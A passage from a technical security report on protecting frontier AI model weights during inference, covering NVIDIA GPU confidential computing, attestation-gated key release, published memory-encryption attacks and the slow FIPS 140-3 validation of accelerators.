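The developer can store and transmit the example checkpoint as ciphertext, but a GPU can't compute with it in that form. To serve the model, the developer has to decrypt all 2 TB and keep it decrypted for as long as the model runs, which may be months. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 GB of HBM, so the weights alone fill 25 H100s. The GPUs also need memory for working data, and servers usually hold eight GPUs each, so the model would realistically occupy four servers, with a total of 32 GPUs and 2.56 TB of HBM.

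### From encrypted file to computation

Each of the four servers loads a quarter of the model, or 500 GB. On an ordinary server, this takes four steps:

1. The server requests the data key. The HSM unwraps it and returns it, and the server then holds the 32-byte key in its system memory.
2. The CPU checks and decrypts the pieces of the checkpoint, which leaves plaintext weights in system memory.
3. The server copies the weights to the GPUs over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and the devices around it.
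4. The GPUs store the weights in HBM and read them from there each time they compute.

Plaintext appears at every step. The table shows who could read it, with and without confidential computing. A hypervisor is software that runs several virtual machines on one physical server.

| Place | Who can read plaintext on an ordinary server | Who can read it with NVIDIA's confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
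| System memory (data key and weights) | Host administrators, whoever controls the hypervisor, anyone who gets a crash dump, someone with a probe on the memory | Software inside the protected virtual machine, and an attacker who defeats the CPU's memory encryption |
| PCIe | Someone with a bus analyser | Nobody without the session key |
| HBM | Anyone who controls the host or the GPU driver | Software inside the protected virtual machine, the GPU's firmware, someone who can open the GPU package and probe it |
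| The GPU's caches and cores | The same people as for HBM | The same as for HBM |
| NVLink, which connects GPUs within a server | Someone with a probe inside the server | The same on Hopper GPUs, nobody without the key on Blackwell |
| Network between servers | Anyone on the path, unless the link is encrypted | No change |

On an ordinary server, the easiest way to get the weights is through administrator access, because an administrator can read a process's memory with standard debugging tools. Erasing the data key after loading doesn't prevent this.

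### Why the processor needs plaintext

A model computes mainly by multiplying weights by other numbers and adding up the results. AES is designed to leave no useful arithmetic relation between a number and its ciphertext, so if a GPU multiplied the ciphertext of 0.5 by 3, decrypting the result would not give 1.5.

The hardware could keep HBM encrypted and decrypt data as it enters the chip, which is how server CPUs protect system memory. But an H100 reads HBM at about 3.35 TB per second. At 3 GB per second per core, matching that rate would take over 1,100 CPU cores per GPU, so the GPU would need dedicated decryption circuits. The weights would still be in plaintext inside the chip.

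Fully homomorphic encryption avoids this in principle, because it uses ciphers that let a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers. It is far too slow for a frontier model. THOR, a system that Moon and colleagues published in 2024, took about 10 minutes on one GPU to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a language model with roughly 110 million weights. The example model has about 9,000 times as many, so one pass would take around two months at the same time per weight. Later systems are faster, but even a thousandfold improvement would leave a pass at an hour and a half, and a model normally needs another pass for each token it writes. THOR also encrypts the user's text but leaves the weights readable to the server, and encrypting the weights too would take even more computation.

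### How NVIDIA's confidential computing works

NVIDIA lets the GPU compute on plaintext but tries to block all other access to it. Its approach starts with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA then extends this protected area to the GPU.

The H100 was the first GPU with comprehensive support for confidential computing. According to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, the hardware reached the market in late 2022, but the supporting software arrived only in July 2023. Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, also supports confidential computing, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support for the newer Rubin platform.

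Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the sequence for setting up and shutting down a protected machine. For the example model, it works roughly like this:

1. The host's operator puts the GPUs into confidential mode and resets them. Each GPU wipes its memory and blocks outside access to it.
2. Each GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware before running it.
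3. The CPU starts the confidential virtual machine.
4. NVIDIA's driver, running inside that machine, carries out a Diffie–Hellman exchange with the GPU. The two sides derive session keys from the result.
5. The GPU provides a signed report on its identity, firmware and settings. Programs can use the GPU only after this report passes verification.
6. The virtual machine loads the weights over an encrypted channel.
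7. At shutdown, the GPU erases its memory and destroys the session keys.

Much of this design is secret, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to reconstruct it by instrumenting NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting calls from its closed software and comparing the results with its patents. They found that the driver and the GPU derive separate keys for different channels from one master secret. They couldn't tell for certain which of two security processors on the GPU sets up confidential mode. Both are inside the protected boundary, so the answer makes little difference to security, but the uncertainty shows that developers have to take much of the design on trust.

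### Encrypted transfers to the GPU

The CPU prevents the GPU from reading the virtual machine's private memory. The virtual machine and the GPU therefore exchange data through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can also read. On the CPU, the virtual machine decrypts the checkpoint with the data key, encrypts the weights again with AES-256-GCM and a session key, and puts them in the buffer. The GPU copies the encrypted weights, checks the authentication tag and decrypts them inside its own memory.

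Both sides count the messages on each channel, and the receiver uses its own count as the nonce. If someone on the host captures an encrypted message and sends it again, the receiver's count will have increased, so the tag will no longer match.

Bounce buffers are slow. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, puts the limit at about 4 GB per second, because the CPU has to do the encryption. At that speed, each GPU in the example would load its 62.5 GB share of the weights in about 16 seconds, or about two minutes if the eight GPUs in a server have to share that bandwidth. Either time is acceptable for a server that then runs for weeks.

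Newer software has probably improved on the 2023 figure. In its operations guide for confidential computing, NVIDIA (2025) advises customers to use OpenSSL 3.5.0 or later, which encrypts faster on recent processors. A developer that also wants validated cryptography on the CPU side should therefore consider the 3.5.9 provider before 3.1.2, and confirm that NVIDIA's driver uses that provider.

Blackwell GPUs can work without the buffer because they support two standards, TDISP and IDE, that let the GPU join the protected area directly and encrypt traffic in the PCIe hardware. The CPU, the firmware, the driver and any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU must support this too. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur still described this method partly as a future option, so a buyer should ask which method a server uses.

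### Links between GPUs

NVIDIA's description of NVLink encryption has changed. In 2023, Nertney described encrypted transfers between Hopper GPUs. The 2025 white paper instead describes Protected PCIe, in which one virtual machine gets all eight Hopper GPUs in a server and the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted. The later description should take precedence, and a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* supports it.

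An attacker would have to attach equipment inside a running server to exploit this. As with the network between servers, the weights themselves are mainly exposed during training. They could also cross NVLink if the loading program sends them to one GPU, which then passes them on.

Blackwell GPUs have circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, but NVIDIA's release notes of August 2025 still limited Blackwell to one GPU per confidential virtual machine. A user in the forum thread later reported eight B200 GPUs working with full NVLink encryption under version 590 of the driver, and NVIDIA now lists the B200 and B300 as supporting up to eight.

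### Whether HBM is encrypted

NVIDIA does not encrypt the H100's HBM, and the GPU's compute engines run unencrypted code on unencrypted data (Nertney). NVIDIA considers the memory safe from common physical tools because it is inside the same package as the processor, with no exposed wires to probe. Any FIPS certificate for the H100's cryptography would not cover weights while they are in HBM, because they are unencrypted there.

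The protection consists of access controls. In confidential mode, the GPU sets aside a protected region of its memory, and hardware firewalls stop the CPU and other GPUs from reading it. Only certain engines on the GPU can move data out of the region, and they encrypt it first. The GPU also disables a debugging port called JTAG, turns off performance counters that could reveal what the GPU is doing, and limits the server's remote-management chip to basic health information.

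NVIDIA's documentation is less clear about Blackwell. In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) states that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic to its video memory, which consists of separate chips on the card. NVIDIA does not state this in the notes for the B200, which uses HBM. It most likely treats HBM on the B200 as it did on the H100, but a developer should ask NVIDIA for a written answer. The marketing pages do not settle the question, because *Confidential AI Solutions* claims only that the technology "encrypts and protects data during execution", which a reader could easily take to mean that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory.

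### What it costs in speed

Confidential computing slows the transfers into and out of a GPU but not the arithmetic inside it. A language model reads its weights from HBM and exchanges relatively little data with the CPU, so it should lose little speed. The main slowdown is a small delay each time the CPU sends the GPU a piece of work, which matters most when the pieces are small.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports tests on B300 GPUs with Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion one-byte weights. The table shows how much output each GPU loses with confidential computing turned on.

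| Simultaneous requests | Loss with 1,024-token inputs | Loss with 8,192-token inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

NVIDIA advertises performance of up to 98 percent of normal. Only two of the 14 tests lost 2 percent or less, and the average loss was just under 4 percent. That loss is still modest, and adding about one GPU for every 25 would offset it.

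The real slowdown could be larger for two reasons. First, NVIDIA ran the comparison without a setting called symmetric memory, which can speed up communication between GPUs. A developer that normally uses this setting should include it in its own baseline measurement. Second, NVIDIA tested one virtual machine, while the example model would need four on H100s. NVIDIA's confidential computing does not support GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. Data moving between GPUs in different servers must therefore pass through the CPU at both ends, with encryption and decryption at each stage. At 4 GB per second, this route could be far slower than a 400-gigabit network card, which can carry 50 GB per second.

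The best way to avoid this is to fit the model into one server. At one byte per weight, the example model takes up 1 TB, which fits in the roughly 1.4 TB of HBM on eight B200s. Rounding the weights to one byte each may slightly reduce the quality of the model's answers, but many developers already do it to save money.

### Key rotation and nonce exhaustion

According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, the software couldn't rotate session keys in the eight-GPU mode on Hopper or the single-GPU mode on Blackwell. In the Hopper mode, it could also run out of nonces, at which point transfers failed and the application crashed. For both problems, NVIDIA told customers to restart the virtual machine, which creates new keys.

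The nonces are 96 bits long. If all 96 bits counted messages, a channel sending a billion messages per second would take about 2.5 trillion years to run out of nonces. NVIDIA warns of exhaustion as a practical problem, so most of the bits presumably have another use, such as identifying the channel. A 32-bit counter, for example, would run out in about five days at 10,000 messages per second.

Stopping is the correct response, since continuing would reuse a nonce and could expose data. This is therefore mainly a reliability problem, and a planned restart every few days deals with it. The lack of key rotation is a smaller risk than NVIDIA's notes suggest. They describe an attacker who collects ciphertext and tries to break the key, which isn't practical against 256-bit AES. Very heavy use of one key does weaken the formal guarantees of GCM, so an assessor may still ask about it.

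It's unclear whether these limits still apply. NVIDIA has since added multi-GPU support for Blackwell, but its operations guide from late 2025 mentions neither key rotation nor nonce exhaustion. A developer should check the release notes for the exact driver version and, if they don't cover these limits, run a long test with heavy traffic before relying on the system.

The operations guide rules out splitting one GPU among several customers. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for running confidential workloads in containers, every GPU on a host must be in confidential mode, and a virtual machine that uses more than one GPU must have all the GPUs on the host.

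### Releasing the data key only to an attested machine

Confidential computing does little for the weights if the HSM will give the data key to any server with the right password. The server should first have to prove what hardware and software it is running. A key broker, which is a program that stands between the servers and the HSM, can enforce this:

1. **Challenge.** The virtual machine asks for the data key, and the broker replies with a random number of at least 128 bits.
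2. **Evidence.** The virtual machine creates a new public and private key. The CPU signs a report containing the broker's number, a hash of the new public key and a measurement of the virtual machine's software, which is a hash taken at start-up. Each GPU signs a report containing the number and measurements of its firmware and settings.
3. **Verification.** A verifier checks that the signatures lead back to genuine Intel or AMD and NVIDIA hardware, that nobody has revoked the certificates, and that the measurements match known good values.
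4. **Policy.** The broker applies the developer's own rules. It might accept only one approved version of the inference software, on a registered server, with debugging turned off.
5. **Release.** The HSM unwraps the data key internally and encrypts it under the virtual machine's new public key. Only that virtual machine can decrypt it.

The hash of the public key ties the key to the report. Without it, an attacker could pass along a genuine report from a protected machine and attach their own public key.

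NVIDIA provides an online service that verifies the GPUs' part of the evidence. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private key into each GPU and keeps no copy. The service checks the GPU's report and returns a signed token with an expiry time. It rejects a random number it has already received from the same GPU, but as Nertney described it in 2023, each instance of the service keeps a record of only its own requests. The broker should therefore choose the number itself and check that the same number comes back.

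NVIDIA's service can also pass a GPU when some measurements don't match, if NVIDIA knows the reason and considers it harmless. This is sensible for most customers, but a developer with frontier weights may want stricter rules, which is one reason for the separate policy step.

A site without an internet connection, such as an SL5 enclave, can run a verifier locally. Its list of revoked certificates will then be out of date between updates, so someone has to carry new lists in on a schedule.

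NVIDIA notes that attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and recommends repeating it regularly. Repeated checks can reveal changes to the GPU's firmware or settings, but the developer can't take back a key it has already released. The useful response to a failed check is to disconnect the server from the network and shut it down.

### When the verifier or the approved software is compromised

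Suppose an attacker controls the verifier and has copied the encrypted checkpoint. The attacker sets up an ordinary, unprotected server and sends the broker a false report, which the verifier marks as genuine. Every field in the report matches the developer's policy, so the HSM encrypts the data key for the attacker's server. All the cryptography has worked correctly, and the log shows a normal release.

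Compromised inference software has a similar effect on a properly protected machine. If the approved version has a flaw that lets a user's request run an attacker's code, the machine still passes attestation, because its measurement covers only the software as it started. The attacker's code can then read the weights from inside the protected area. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the confidential virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection too.

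| Compromised part | What the attacker can do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Get the data key on an unprotected server | A second verifier that must agree; a separate list of registered servers |
| Reference measurements | Make altered firmware look approved | Signed measurements; a copy that the developer checks independently |
| Broker's policy | Approve other software or servers | A quorum for every policy change |
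| Build process for inference software | Put malicious code into the approved version | Independent builds that must produce the same hash; code review |
| Running inference software | Read the weights in a protected machine | A cap on outbound traffic; separate data keys for each server's share |

The verifier and the broker need protection at least as strong as the HSM's, because anyone who controls them can get the key without attacking the HSM. If NVIDIA verifies its own GPUs, the developer also depends on one company for both the hardware and the check. A second, independent verifier reduces dependence on NVIDIA's online service, but it still relies on NVIDIA's signing keys and published measurements.

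### Physical attacks in 2025

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on CPU memory encryption. All three required physical access to the server to place a device between the processor and its memory modules. Intel's SGX, which appears in the table, protects individual programs rather than whole virtual machines.

| Attack | Researchers | Access and equipment | What it exposed |
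|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | Access to a server with DDR4 memory; a device costing about $50 | Plaintext in Intel SGX; a way round attestation in AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | Access to a server with DDR4 memory; equipment costing under $1,000 | The SGX key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix | Access to a server with DDR5 memory, plus administrator rights; equipment costing under $1,000 | Secrets in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including Intel attestation keys |

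TEE.fail matters most for weights because current GPU servers use DDR5 and rely on TDX or SEV-SNP. With a stolen Intel key, the researchers could forge a report that made a CPU appear fully protected and present it with a genuine report from a GPU that wasn't attached to any protected machine. This was possible because the GPU's report did not prove which virtual machine was using the GPU. A key broker that accepted both reports would release the data key to a server whose owner could read everything. The researchers did not read HBM or extract a GPU's signing key.

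Battering RAM and WireTap weaken the attestation chain that GPUs depend on, although they did not target GPUs. The CPU side receives the data key and decrypts the weights first, so a GPU's attestation report is useful only if the CPU's report is true.

Intel and AMD replied that their products don't cover physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. NVIDIA said physical controls could reduce the risk. Two months before TEE.fail, however, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection from devices on the DDR memory bus among the goals of NVIDIA's confidential computing. NVIDIA depends on the CPU makers for that protection, which they don't offer.

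The three attacks can be carried out without an expensive laboratory. They require physical access, so a guarded room with cameras and locked racks is a reasonable defence. At a cloud site, however, the people with that access work for the provider, which the developer hoped not to have to trust. The developer can require the broker to accept only registered CPUs and GPUs in known locations. An attacker would then have to tamper with one of those servers instead of buying a similar one and working on it at home.

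### Whether it is worth using for weights

Confidential computing changes who has to be trusted. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) distinguishes the owner of the model, the owner of the data and the company that provides the computers. The provider can read both the model and the data if they are unprotected. Confidential computing prevents the provider's administrators, and intruders who have taken over the host, from copying the weights with ordinary tools.

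RAND recommends using confidential computing on weights largely because it reduces the number of people and programs with access. RAND also sets conditions, including that the protected environment run only code that the developer has specified in advance, audited and signed. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), which describes how to run a model so that prompts and weights are decrypted only inside attested environments. The design rightly covers the process for building the protected software as well as the machines that run it, because an attacker who controls the build can have malicious code approved.

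The main objection is that authorised inference code still has access to the plaintext weights, and there is a lot of that code. In NVIDIA's B300 test, the protected virtual machine contained a full Ubuntu operating system, the GPU driver, container software and SGLang, a large program for serving language models. A serious flaw in any of them could expose the weights. Confidential computing also doesn't stop an engineer who is allowed to change the approved software from extracting the weights, or a customer from training an imitation of the model on its answers.

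Confidential computing can make some attacks harder to notice. Security tools on the host can't inspect a confidential virtual machine, and full confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters. The developer has to either monitor the network from outside or run monitoring inside the protected machine, which adds code that can read the weights.

I think the objection limits what confidential computing can achieve but doesn't justify leaving it off. At a cloud site, it makes it hard for the provider's administrators to copy the model, and it reduces the GPUs' output by only a few percent. At the developer's own site the gain is smaller, though it still covers administrators who have no reason to see the weights. The developer benefits much more if the protected software is small, with no remote login, no general-purpose tools, and one network service that accepts prompts and returns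 text. If that software fails anyway, a cap on outbound data enforced in separate hardware limits how much of the model an intruder can copy.

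## Using accelerators that are not yet validated

The strong SC-13 entry for the example checkpoint leaves one row open, the one for transfers of weights to and between GPUs, where a validated module may not exist. NVIDIA's H100 got a FIPS 140-3 certificate in the summer of 2026, more than three and a half years after it went on sale. None of its successors appear on NIST's public lists from late November 2026. A developer that wants current hardware therefore has to decide what to do without a certificate, possibly for most of the hardware's working life.

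### From the laboratory to the certificate

A module first appears on NIST's list of implementations under test, if the vendor wants it there. NIST describes this list as a marketing service for vendors that have a contract with an accredited laboratory. When the laboratory submits its test report, the module moves to a second list, of modules in process, and usually passes through these stages:

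1. **Cost recovery.** The laboratory pays NIST's fee.
2. **Pending review.** The report waits until a reviewer is free.
3. **Review.** The CMVP reads the report.
4. **Comment resolution.** The CMVP sends questions, and the laboratory and vendor answer them. The list shows whose turn it is.
5. **Finalization.** The CMVP prepares the certificate.

A module can also move back to an earlier stage of validation. In July 2026, Futurex's GSP4000 HSM was waiting for its laboratory to resubmit the report, and since 28 October it has been waiting for a reviewer.

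sec-certs, a project from Masaryk University, archives NIST's lists almost daily, which makes it possible to see how long each stage takes. The table compares Amazon's Nitro Card Security Engine, from sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, with an Intel network-card module and NVIDIA's Vera PSC module.

| Days spent | AWS Nitro engine | Intel network-card module | NVIDIA Vera PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost recovery | Not shown | Not shown | 4 |
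| Waiting for a reviewer | 329 | 250 | 22 |
| In review | 25 | 50 | 51, still in review on 6 November 2026 |
| Resolving comments | 23 | 41 | Not reached |
| Total | 377 | 341 | 77 so far |

The wait for review to begin took 329 days, or 87 percent of the Nitro engine's time in the validation process. The module was listed under one stage name for the first 301 days and under another for the remaining 28, because NIST renamed the stages in March 2026. The review and comments together took under seven weeks.

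The laboratory stage can be longer still. About 30 of the 226 modules on NIST's list of 28 November 2026 had been there since 2024. Some of those projects may have stalled or been abandoned, but the list doesn't show which, so only the vendor can give a buyer a useful date.

### Why the queue got shorter

The number of modules in process rose in the first half of 2026 and then fell quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Modules in process |
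|---|---|
| 9 February | 281 |
| 5 June | 315 |
| 25 July | 245 |
| 6 September | 201 |
| 30 November | 181 |

The first four figures come from sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) and later snapshots, and the last comes from NIST. A shorter list could mean that the CMVP was working faster, that laboratories were submitting fewer modules, or that vendors were abandoning validation.

Certificate numbers suggest that faster work was the main cause. The CMVP issued certificate 5051 on 5 August 2025 (NIST, 2025) and certificate 5331 on 16 June 2026 (Mobile-ID, *NIST CMVP VALIDATION RECORD*), a rise of 280 in 315 days, or about 0.9 a day. It issued another 139 in the next 51 days, or 2.7 a day, based on atsec's date of 6 August 2026 for certificate 5470. The pace then dropped to a little over one a day, judging by the OpenSSL provider's certificate 5586 in November.

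At 2.7 certificates a day, the CMVP would have issued about 135 in the 50 days between 5 June and 25 July. The list shrank by 70 over the same period, so roughly 65 new reports must have arrived. The estimate is rough because some certificates are rebranded copies of existing ones that need little review.

The reason the CMVP sped up is less clear. NIST's list doesn't give one, but the approaching end of FIPS 140-2 in September is a more likely cause than the White House order of June 2026, which told NIST to make validation faster. Most modules certified that month were already well into review when the order came out.

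Waits for a reviewer got shorter. In February, more than half of the modules named on the list were waiting for one. On 30 November, only 13 of the 172 named modules were waiting, and nine of those had entered that stage since 28 October. The Vera module's 22-day wait is consistent with this.

But some of the delay may have moved into the review stage. On 30 November, 69 named modules were in review, and 20 of them had been there at least two months. Another 52 were waiting for their laboratories to address comments, and adding CMVP staff would not speed that up.

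### How the H100 got its certificate

| Date | Status of the H100 |
|---|---|
| Late 2022 | On sale |
| July 2023 | Software for confidential computing available |
| 25 August 2025 | Date of its entry on the laboratory-testing list |
| 14 October 2025 | Still in laboratory testing |
| 9 February 2026 | Waiting for a reviewer |
| 25 July 2026 | In comment resolution, with the CMVP due to act |
| Between 28 July and 5 August 2026 | Certificate 5446 |

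The laboratory dates come from sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2025). *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an undated announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that helped NVIDIA through the process, gives the certificate number and the level (Level 2). The validation date can be estimated from the certificate number, because the CMVP numbers certificates roughly in order and atsec's list dates certificate 5445 to 28 July and 5461 to 5 August.

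About 44 months passed between the H100's release and its certificate, and the CMVP's queue accounts for at most nine and a half of them. The GPU had been on sale for about 33 months before the date of its laboratory entry in August 2025, and the certificate followed 11 months later. NVIDIA may have started preparing long before that entry, since listing is voluntary, but a faster CMVP would still not have produced a certificate anywhere near the H100's launch. A vendor that wants an early certificate has to begin laboratory work before it ships the product.

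Corsec's announcement doesn't specify which functions, hardware versions or firmware the certificate covers. Those details are in the certificate and the security policy that NIST links from it, and they decide how much the certificate is worth for the example checkpoint. The developer should look for four things:

- **The transfer engine.** The certificate is most useful if the boundary includes the circuits that decrypt weights arriving over PCIe with AES-GCM. A boundary around only the GPU's security processor might cover start-up checks and attestation signatures but not the weights.
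- **The key exchange.** The GPU and the driver agree on session keys, so the policy should cover the GPU's side of that exchange.
- **The part number.** NVIDIA sells the H100 both as a plug-in card and as a module for eight-GPU servers. The H200, a later Hopper GPU with more memory, is a different product and needs its own entry.
- **The firmware.** A driver update may call for newer firmware than the laboratory tested.

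Whatever the policy lists, the weights in HBM remain in plaintext.

### Blackwell, Rubin, TPUs and Trainium

NIST's late-November lists of modules in process and modules in laboratory testing don't name a Blackwell or Rubin GPU, or any other NVIDIA module. That is weak evidence that NVIDIA hasn't submitted one, because vendors can keep entries hidden. Nine entries on the first list and one on the second were hidden. Modules also leave both lists once they are certified, so the developer should search NIST's database of validated modules by vendor.

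A missing entry does not show what happened to a module. The Vera PSC module was in review under NVIDIA's name on 6 November but was no longer listed by 30 November. NVIDIA could have hidden the entry or withdrawn the module, or the CMVP could have certified it. Certification is plausible on timing alone, since the Nitro engine went from the start of review to finalization in 48 days and the Intel module took 91. But Vera is a server CPU that NVIDIA pairs with Rubin GPUs, and the module's name suggests a security controller inside that CPU. A certificate for the module would not cover encryption in the GPU.

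If a Blackwell GPU entered a laboratory in December 2026 and took as long as the H100 did, its certificate would arrive in about November 2027. The shorter queue might save a few months. A Rubin GPU could follow the same schedule if NVIDIA submitted it at the same time, but vendors often validate one generation and reuse the work for the next.

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are in a similar position. On 28 November, Google had five modules in laboratory testing, including an inline encryption engine and one for data going to solid-state drives. Amazon had eight, including engines for network and storage traffic on its Nitro cards. None of the module names refers to a TPU or a Trainium chip. Both companies also had software libraries and HSMs in process, but no named accelerator.

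The missing certificate may matter less than it seems for these chips, because they are mainly available as a cloud service and other parts of the provider's servers handle storage and networking. A developer that rents Trainium servers can ask Amazon which Nitro engines the servers use and what the engines' certificate numbers are. It should also ask what encrypts traffic between the Trainium chips themselves. If nothing does, or if the component that does has no certificate, the developer is in the same position as with a Blackwell GPU.

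### Moving the required encryption to other modules

The most useful option is to have validated modules do all the encryption that the rules require, so that compliance doesn't depend on the accelerator. For the example checkpoint, validated modules can do nearly all of it.

**On the CPU**, a validated library checks and decrypts the 29,803 pieces. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes specify Ubuntu 24.04 inside the protected virtual machine, and atsec lists Level 1 certificates for that system's OpenSSL module (January 2026) and kernel cryptography (March 2026). But Ubuntu 24.04 comes with an older OpenSSL than the 3.5.0 that NVIDIA recommends for fast transfers. The developer could install the 3.5.9 provider instead, but would have to record Ubuntu as a port if the provider's policy doesn't list it.

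AMD also has Level 1 certificates for the security coprocessors in its "Genoa" and "Turin" server CPUs. The developer should read the security policies for these certificates before assuming they cover memory encryption, since the coprocessor that manages keys can be separate from the circuits that encrypt memory.

**In storage**, file encryption covers the checkpoint, but a validated drive helps with caches and crash dumps. The choice depends heavily on the supplier. SanDisk's Ultrastar DC SN655, a data-centre drive, got a Level 2 certificate on 16 July 2026. Four SK hynix drives had been waiting for review since 2025, one of them for nearly 16 months. Later submissions overtook them, so the delay is probably specific to those four. An unpaid fee is one possible cause, because NIST doesn't assign a reviewer until the laboratory has paid. Two Solidigm and two Samsung drives were in comment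 resolution with their laboratories. Samsung's entries for whole drives had fallen from 13 in July to three, so many buyers may have gained options over the autumn.

Validated software can protect the network links from storage and between sites. Validated encryption is harder to get on network cards. Intel's module reached finalization in May 2026, but "control plane" in its name suggests that it protects management traffic rather than the bulk data. Amazon's Nitro networking module had been in laboratory testing since September 2025.

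Confidential mode on NVIDIA GPUs makes it easier to encrypt data moving between servers with validated software, because the data already passes through the CPUs, where that software can run. At the 4 GB per second that the bounce buffer allowed in 2023, two CPU cores at each end would be enough to encrypt and decrypt the data. That speed is too slow for training the example model, but it may be enough for a model that only answers users.

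The path from the CPU to the GPU and the links between GPUs in the server still lack validated encryption. Using a validated library for the CPU's end of the PCIe transfer doesn't change that, because an unvalidated circuit in the GPU still negotiates the key and decrypts the data. The developer can claim validated encryption for every stored copy and every network transfer of the 2 TB of weights, but should state that the claim doesn't extend past the CPU.

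### Leaving the GPU's own encryption on

The GPU's encryption should stay on even if the developer gets no compliance credit for it. An unvalidated AES-GCM circuit still stops a device on the PCIe bus from reading weights, and encryption reduced output by just under 4 percent in NVIDIA's own tests. The security plan can list it as an additional layer that isn't needed to meet any requirement.

Labelling the layer this way lets the developer install new GPU firmware the day it comes out, since the update puts no certificate at risk. The developer can also accept temporary limits, such as the lack of key rotation that NVIDIA reported for Blackwell in August 2025, and handle them with planned restarts.

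Someone might later drop a required layer of encryption because the GPU provides an extra one. For example, an engineer might turn off file encryption on the local cache because "the GPU encrypts everything", which would leave 500 GB of weights in plaintext on each H100 server's disk. The plan should therefore name the validated module that meets each requirement and not list the GPU as meeting any of them.

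### Waiting, or buying older hardware

Developers that wait for a certificate before buying an accelerator will buy it late in its product life. A developer that had insisted on a validated H100 would have waited until mid-2026 to install a GPU from 2022, and few AI developers could stay competitive with a delay that long.

A developer can usually buy an accelerator before it is validated and claim credit for the validation later. If NVIDIA gets a Blackwell GPU validated with the same hardware version as the developer's, the developer may only need to install the tested firmware. In the purchase contract, the developer can ask NVIDIA or the server maker which hardware versions it plans to submit, to which laboratory, and when, and a refusal to answer probably means the vendor has no schedule.

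Older hardware is the better choice when a contract explicitly demands a validated accelerator. Suppose the developer rounds the example model to one byte per weight, which makes it 1 TB. The two choices then look like this:

| | Validated older GPUs | Newer GPUs without a known certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 16 H100s in two servers, with 1.28 TB of HBM | 8 B200s in one server, with about 1.4 TB of HBM |
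| Certificate | 5446, if the part number and firmware match | None known on 30 November 2026 |
| Links between GPUs in a server | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted with recent drivers |
| Traffic between servers | Passes through the CPUs, which slows it | None needed to run the model |
| Weights in HBM | Plaintext | Probably plaintext |

The validated H100s encrypt less than the B200s. A buyer who chose them for the certificate alone would leave NVLink traffic in plaintext and spread the model across two servers, which gives an intruder one more machine to attack. However, the certificate provides independent evidence about the encryption the H100 does have. The B200 server looks safer for a private developer whose main concern is theft, but the H100s may be the only acceptable choice for one with a strict federal contract.

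Older hardware also remains useful for particular work. For example, the developer could run an agency's requests on H100s and everyone else's on B200s, with a separate wrapping key for each group of servers.

### Writing the exception

Where the developer uses an unvalidated accelerator, it should record the gap precisely. An exception for the B200 server could read as follows:

| Item | Entry |
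|---|---|
| Scope | PCIe and NVLink traffic inside one named eight-GPU server, and weights in HBM |
| Validated up to | The OpenSSL provider on the CPU, which decrypts the checkpoint |
| Reason | No B200 entry on NIST's lists of 28 and 30 November 2026, and no certificate in NIST's database on the day of the check |
| Encryption in use | The GPU's AES-256-GCM, with no compliance credit; none for HBM |
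| Compensating measures | Guarded room and locked rack; key release only to registered, attested servers; a hardware cap on outbound traffic |
| Owner | The named head of infrastructure security |
| Review | Every three months, and whenever NVIDIA announces a certificate |
| Ends when | A certificate covers this hardware and firmware, and the server runs them in approved mode |

The compensating measures have to address the specific gap. A locked rack helps against someone trying to attach a probe to NVLink, and the outbound cap limits an intruder who is already inside the server. Longer passwords or more staff training would not protect either place. The review date matters because exceptions tend to become permanent. A developer that had written one for the H100 in 2023 could have left it unreviewed after the certificate arrived in 2026.

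A federal agency can't use such a document to excuse itself from FIPS 140-3, since FISMA has no provision for waivers. The agency can only record that it treats the traffic as plaintext and protects it by other means. If the information requires cryptographic protection at that point, the agency needs different hardware.

### A patched version or a validated one

Even a certified accelerator can lose its coverage when it is updated, because the certificate applies only to specific versions and the vendor keeps finding flaws. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA required firmware 1.2.0 for its eight-GPU Blackwell boards. If the CMVP had certified that version, the certificate would no longer have covered the GPU after a security update to a later one.

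People who favour staying on the validated version argue that patches can break cryptography. Debian's OpenSSL generated weak keys because a maintainer had changed the code to silence a warning. Independent testing is supposed to catch changes like that. A fixed version also gives an assessor something definite to check, whereas a general permission to patch lets a vendor call any new release a security fix.

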